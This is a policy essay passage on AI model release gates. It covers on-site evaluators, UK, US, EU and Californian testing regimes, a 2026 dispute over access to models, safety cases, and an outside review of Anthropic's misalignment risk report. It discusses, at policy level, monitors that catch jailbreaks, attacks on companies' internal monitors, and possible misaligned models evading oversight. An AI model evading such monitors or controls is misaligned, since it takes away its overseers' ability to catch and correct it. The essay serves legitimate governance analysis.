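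Testing on a company's premises reduces some risks to its secrets and adds others. Remote testing of sensitive systems can require a company to send credentials over the internet, where attackers may steal them, while a visitor can work on a company computer in a locked room. The European Central Bank's inspectors get secure offices and can read a bank's systems without changing them. However, visitors overhear conversations and learn how engineers solve problems, and it is hard to keep that knowledge from a rival who later hires them. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervising evaluators, limiting what they may take away, and requiring them to wait before joining a competitor.

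They compare that waiting period to an American rule that bars some senior bank examiners for one year from taking paid work from a bank they supervised. A ban on joining a competitor protects the company's secrets, whereas the banking rule removes a reason for examiners to go easy on a possible future employer. Embedded evaluators would also need a rule like the banking one, since the companies they inspect are among the most attractive employers in their field.

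Companies also worry about what evaluators will find. A court once ordered the American bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, and an AI company could be ordered to hand over an evaluator's report in the same way. If assessments stay voluntary, the companies that agree to them take on legal and reputational risks that others avoid. Charnock and colleagues accept that companies will have to bear much of this risk, because an assessment that could never embarrass the company would not provide much assurance.

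The terms of publication therefore matter a great deal. Under their recommendations, a company could remove sensitive details from a report, but the evaluator would keep editorial control and state whether the omissions affect the conclusions. They also mention, as an option, a clause letting a company withdraw before publication. A company could use this clause in the cases the public most needs to know about. The evaluator should at least be free to announce that the company withdrew.

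Another obstacle is that few organisations can do this work, and they may have to take staff away from tests before release. The proposal involves governments only as a last resort, when a company and its board fail to deal with a serious concern. AISI has relevant experience from attacking companies' internal monitors and can draw on secret intelligence that private evaluators lack. But an American company may be less willing to host another government's staff in its offices than METR's, particularly after the White House hold.

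## How a threshold could decide whether a model is released

An institute can find a dangerous ability a month before launch, and the launch can still go ahead on schedule. A test result can hold a model back only if there is a release gate, a rule under which a company releases a model only if it meets stated conditions. A complete gate has five parts:

- a line that someone fixes before seeing the results
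- a test that shows which side of the line a model falls on
- a tester with enough access to run the test properly
- someone with the authority to decide
- a consequence for a model that is over the line

If a company sets its threshold after seeing the test results, it can set it just above them. Testers can't run even a good test without access to the model. And if nobody with authority has to act on the result, the company can accept the tester's findings and still release the model. The consequence of crossing the threshold could be a ban, a release to fewer customers, or a later release with stronger safeguards.

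The table compares the main arrangements in force in December 2026.

| Arrangement | Line | Tester | Who decides | Consequence of crossing the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company policy | The company's own | The company, sometimes with outsiders | The company | Usually stronger safeguards |
| UK testing | None published | AISI, if the company agrees | The company | None in law |
| US federal framework | Classified | Federal agencies, if the company agrees | The company | Early government access for up to 30 days |
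| EU AI Act and code of practice | The company's own risk tiers | The company and outside evaluators; the Commission can also evaluate | The company, then the Commission | Restrictions on sale, or fines |
| California's SB 53 | The company's own published thresholds | The company, sometimes with outsiders | The company | A fine if it breaks its own policy |

In every row the company makes the first decision. Only the EU's arrangement includes an authority that can overrule it.

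### The company decides alone

A company with a safety policy can set the threshold, test the model and decide whether to release it, all by itself. It knows the model best and can act within hours, faster than any public body could. But it loses money when it decides against a release.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with cyber safeguards even though the model met the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber ability. OpenAI's policy requires safeguards at that threshold but does not rule out a release. The decision then depends on whether OpenAI itself judges the safeguards to be good enough.

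A company can also change its own thresholds. xAI dropped specific thresholds from its draft policy after Grok 4 exceeded those for cyber ability. Outsiders may not learn whether a company has followed the thresholds it published. On 16 September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), together with groups as different as Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies, told the US Senate that neither lawmakers nor the public had meaningful insight into this. The coalition asked for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits, including before a company uses a model internally.

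### Voluntary tests by a government

Adding a government tester improves only one part of the release decision. AISI can tell a company that its safeguards are weak, and the company can then fix them, but if the company disagrees, AISI can do nothing more. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 gave British ministers a power to make regulations on AI safety, aimed mainly at illegal AI-generated content, but Rough found in October that they had not used it.

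The American arrangement does have a threshold, but it is secret. The executive order of June 2026 gave the Treasury, working with the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA, 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring models' cyber abilities and to set the threshold for a "covered frontier model", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The White House finalised the voluntary framework in August without disclosing the metrics or the date when companies would start using it, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). The text was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

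The reasons for keeping test questions secret don't apply to the rules on who gets access, for how long, and what happens next. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition from left and right wanted the framework published. The large companies had seen it in advance, while the White House had largely left out open-source developers. A small developer could therefore be working towards a threshold that only its biggest competitors know about.

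A model that crosses the American threshold can still be released, but the government gets access to it before other trusted partners do. Those partners then use their own early access to strengthen critical infrastructure. This early warning could prevent a lot of damage if defenders repair their software before attackers get a similar model.

On 29 September the White House announced a second voluntary arrangement, an accord with the industry. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). The White House's AI task force adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). On 3 December the task force's chairs and company leaders set deadlines for four goals of the accord, one of which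 is to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), which relayed Semafor's report, described the accord as nonbinding. If the companies pick and pay the auditors, the auditors will have a reason to please them.

### The access dispute of September 2026

The voluntary model had its hardest test in the autumn, when a third party intervened between AISI and the companies.

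Anthropic had already launched Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI. It said the model was available only to a set of American organisations and that it was working with the US government to widen access. On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

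*White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg. A senior American official told Politico that the government made the request because it wanted to secure American systems before partners saw the models, and because the companies were American. Bloomberg reported that earlier in the year the US government had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. After that, Anthropic might not treat a White House request as optional.

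The hold lasted 17 days. According to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), the Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its decision. Neither President Trump's representatives nor the two companies immediately commented. AISI later tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, which shows that access had resumed.

No published evidence shows that a dangerous model reached the public because of the hold. American agencies were doing their own reviews, and AISI could still test models once they went on general sale, except for Mythos 5.1, which only selected American organisations could use. The American reasoning was also defensible, because a government that learns of a new hacking ability will want to protect its own networks first.

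The dispute weakened the idea that AISI's access depends only on its relationship with the companies. Both had cooperated with AISI for almost three years, and AISI lost access without falling out with either. Decisions in Washington ended the access and later restored it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri concluded that AISI can no longer take privileged access for granted. A British law could require companies to submit models before selling them in Britain, but an American company might then face conflicting demands from two governments.

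On 29 November, AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), warned in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though they called this highly uncertain. They also wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems, as The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported.

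Burnham read parts of the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day, according to the transcript Byrne (2026) published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. These passages were about AI companies using AI to build their next models, not AISI's access. He then set out four principles: human control, transparency, independent verification and AI for the public good. Independent experts, "potentially embedded within the AI labs", would do the verification.

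The government's practical response remained voluntary. It asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Burnham also set up a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. The Budget added £500 million for testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences and protecting public services. The extra money will help AISI build better tests, but it would not have shortened the September hold.

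### Penalties in Europe and the American states

The EU comes closest to having a legally enforceable threshold for release. Under its code of practice, a company should release a model only if it judges the remaining risks acceptable by its own criteria. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models itself, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their providers, as The Next Web reported that month.

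The maximum fine is €15 million or, for companies with worldwide turnover above €500 million, 3% of that turnover. A company with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion, enough to affect its decision about a launch date.

The Commission does not have to approve a model before its release, so the threshold works mainly through the threat of enforcement afterwards. Since companies define their own risk tiers, the easiest case to prove would probably be against one that ignored its own criteria. It would be much harder to prove that criteria a company had applied honestly were too lax, because the EU has set no level of acceptable risk to compare them with.

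The summer's break-ins may show how far these powers extend. Bloomberg reported on 4 December, according to Reuters, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers argue the Act's research exemption covers such testing. If they are right, the EU's powers begin when a model goes on the market, and a company could run a dangerous model internally without breaking these rules.

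California's SB 53 uses a lighter version of the same idea. Large developers must publish and follow a safety policy, and must publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. The state can fine them up to $1 million for each violation. Making a company's promise a legal duty is an improvement, but the company can still choose a lenient policy, and the fine is tiny compared with the revenue from a leading model. New York's RAISE Act also focuses on what developers must plan for and disclose.

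In 2024, California's legislature passed a stricter rule, SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because it singled out models by their size and cost. He thought this could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller models might be just as dangerous.

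### Proposals in London and Washington

In its November 2026 report, the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee called for a regulator separate from AISI. The committee had already found that Britain has no definition of acceptable harm, so under its plan someone would have to set the limit as well as enforce it.

AISI learns a great deal because companies show it unreleased models and talk openly about their weaknesses. Companies would probably be more guarded if the same staff could block a launch, which is a practical reason to keep AISI separate from the regulator. But the regulator would still rely on AISI for evidence, so a company that feared the regulator would have the same reason to tell AISI less. A legal duty to grant access would matter more than separating the two bodies.

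The government had not accepted the idea by early December. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in the autumn that he was not going to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). He argued that British copyright law already makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model in the country. A lawyer told Breese that this overstated the law, because a developer who trains on unlicensed material risks a civil lawsuit, which is different from a ban. Narayan's argument also has little to do with release, since copyright limits on training in Britain would not keep out a model trained in California.

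In mid-October, while the main frontier AI bill was before Congress, Politico published a rival draft that Anthropic had been circulating confidentially. Safety advocates called Anthropic's draft the weaker of the two, according to The Next Web. Under it, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, but Anthropic said the wording of that provision was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it. The September coalition instead wants a federal minimum that states can add to.

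The court test in Anthropic's draft would be very hard to pass. If the government brought AISI's Zero Energy results for GPT-6.2 Astra, a judge could accept them all and still ask who was about to use the model, against which target, and why the company's safeguards would fail. The government could not answer those questions with any confidence using the best published risk models. The word "imminent" makes the test harder still, because criminals might take months to build an attack around a newly released model.

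Requiring a court's approval does protect against a different danger, which is that a government able to block a model on its own might use that power to favour a friendly company or pressure another country. The September hold was a reminder that governments have interests besides safety. A law could still require a judge's approval but lower the standard of evidence. For example, it could let the government delay a release for a fixed period if it shows a substantial risk, and require stronger evidence for a longer delay.

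The underlying disagreement is about who should carry the burden of proof. When the evidence is weak, the side that has to prove its case usually loses. Under Anthropic's draft, the government would have to prove that a model is dangerous, so most models would be released. If companies had to prove their models were safe instead, many releases might stall.

### Safety cases

A safety case puts that burden on the developer, who can no longer just compare a score with a line.

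The argument begins with a main claim, such as "offering this model through our servers will not significantly increase damage from cyberattacks". The developer divides this into smaller claims that someone can check. One might be that the model refuses harmful requests, supported by the hours experts spent trying to make it comply. Another might be that monitors catch most users who get past the refusals, supported by trials with planted attacks. A reviewer can then challenge the weakest step without judging the whole argument at once.

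*Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) sorts arguments that a model is safe into four kinds. The developer can argue that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it, or that it can be trusted to behave well even though it could do harm. The fourth kind, meant for much more powerful systems, relies on the judgement of AI advisers that have earned trust.

If a model is below a capability threshold, its developer can use the inability argument, and the safety case may be short. Above the threshold, the developer can no longer use that argument and has to defend its controls or the model's behaviour. OpenAI, for example, could not now argue that GPT-6.2 Astra is unable to break into a company network. The threshold therefore determines how much more a developer has to prove, and the safety case is the basis for judging whether it has done so.

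This combination handles some problems better than a single threshold. A safety case can cover several abilities that are dangerous only together, and it can address internal deployment as well as release, with a separate argument for each. It also leaves companies free to invent better safeguards, since no rule prescribes which ones to use.

However, an argument becomes weaker with each uncertain claim it depends on. If a case needs five independent claims to be true and a reviewer is 95% sure of each, the reviewer should be only about 77% sure of all five. Adding safeguards can make protection stronger, since three independent safeguards that each miss one attack in ten would together miss only one in a thousand. But a jailbreak that gets past a model may also get past a monitor built from a similar model, and stopping the attack would then depend almost entirely on the third safeguard.

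Whoever writes a safety case also usually wants the system to be approved. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft with a completed safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and 14 people died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review, published in 2009, found that the people who prepared the case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and had missed the fire hazard. AI developers might similarly assume that a model is safe because its predecessors caused no disaster.

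Even with a safety case, someone has to decide what "safe enough" means, and that choice is as political as setting a numerical threshold.

### What outside reviewers found in Anthropic's argument

Few people outside the companies have checked an argument like this in detail. METR did so in its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October 2026. Anthropic had claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July 2026.

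METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but mostly for a different reason. It attributed the low risk chiefly to the models' still limited abilities, and much less to the safeguards or Anthropic's training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the methods used would have detected a higher risk.

A gate that checked only the conclusion would have passed these models without detecting that the argument for low risk relied mainly on their limited ability. That argument gets weaker with every more capable model, and Anthropic had released several by the end of November. If safeguards had been the main reason for the low risk, the company could have reused more of its argument for the next model. METR's agreement about July therefore offers limited reassurance about December. AISI's warning that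 current techniques might not be adequate for more capable systems supports the same conclusion.

Access also affected the verdict. METR saw examples that the public report leaves out, and these made it think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. At the November hearing, Byrne complained to Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence about how it uses AI to keep AI safe. Some redactions are necessary, because a list of gaps in a company's monitoring would help an attacker or a misbehaving model. But when the missing material changes the conclusion, the evaluator needs to be able to tell readers, as METR did.

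METR had unusually good access, but its review came about three months after the date it assessed, and no rule required Anthropic or anyone with authority to act on the findings. For a review like this to determine whether a model is released, it would have to finish before deployment, and someone other than the company would have to decide whether the remaining doubts were acceptable.

### Objections to release gates

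When a review delays a release, the company loses sales and the public goes without the model's benefits. The lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) recounts that the May draft of the American order allowed up to 90 days for review, that some in the industry wanted 14, and that the signed order settled on 30. AISI estimates that the length of cyber task that frontier models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, it grows by about 7% in 14 days, 16% in 30 days and 55% in 90. A company could lose its lead during a 90-day wait, but probably not during a 30-day one.

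Much of the testing can also happen while a company uses the model internally, which it often does for weeks before release anyway. The problem with a voluntary gate is that only the companies that cooperate have to wait. Binding rules would at least slow competitors in the same market equally.

Any release threshold will block some harmless models and pass some dangerous ones. Suppose companies release 20 frontier models a year and two of them are dangerous. A test that flags 90% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones would flag an average of 1.8 of each per year, so half of its warnings would be wrong. It would also miss a dangerous model about once every five years. A stricter test might flag 99% of dangerous models and 40% of harmless ones. It would miss a dangerous model only about once every 50 years, but nearly four in five of its warnings would be false.

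These errors are a good argument against automatic bans but a weaker one against gates. If a flagged model goes on to closer testing or gets stronger safeguards, a false warning takes up some weeks and staff time. Missed dangers are harder to deal with. Testing after release helps if the company runs the model on its own servers and someone can make it withdraw the model.

A release threshold for an open-weight model only works if it is applied before the weights are published, because nobody can recall downloaded copies. The European Commission could stop a company from offering the weights in Europe, but copies would continue to circulate.

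The developer of an open model has fewer arguments for a safety case. It cannot rely on protections that users can remove, such as monitoring and refusals, so it mostly has to argue that the model is unable to do serious harm. That implies a stricter threshold for open weights than for a hosted model with the same abilities. Many developers would object, with some reason, that such a rule gives the most capable models to a handful of large companies. Burnham told MPs that developers should concentrate models "in the hands of good actors", which leaves open who decides which actors are good. A strict threshold is easier to defend if it applies only to abilities that attackers cannot already get from another open model.

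Britain cannot order a Chinese company to delay publishing a model, and it has little power over an American one. The EU regulates sales, so its rules apply to any company that wants European customers, wherever it trained its models. This works for a market as large as the EU, but if Britain did the same, a company might choose not to release its model there, as Anthropic at first released Mythos 5.1 only in the United States. Sales rules also don't apply to a developer that gives its weights away and has nothing to sell.

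A national gate would still be useful. Most of the strongest models come from a few American companies, so an American or European gate would cover much of the danger for as long as those companies stay ahead. To cover the rest, the governments of the countries where developers work would have to agree on a threshold. Burnham wants an agreement, which he calls the Manchester Compact, during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, which includes both the United States and China. He has acknowledged that the world can't wait for the leaders' summit that November to act. AISI is due to publish proposed international standards for discussion before the G20's next meeting, in Miami.
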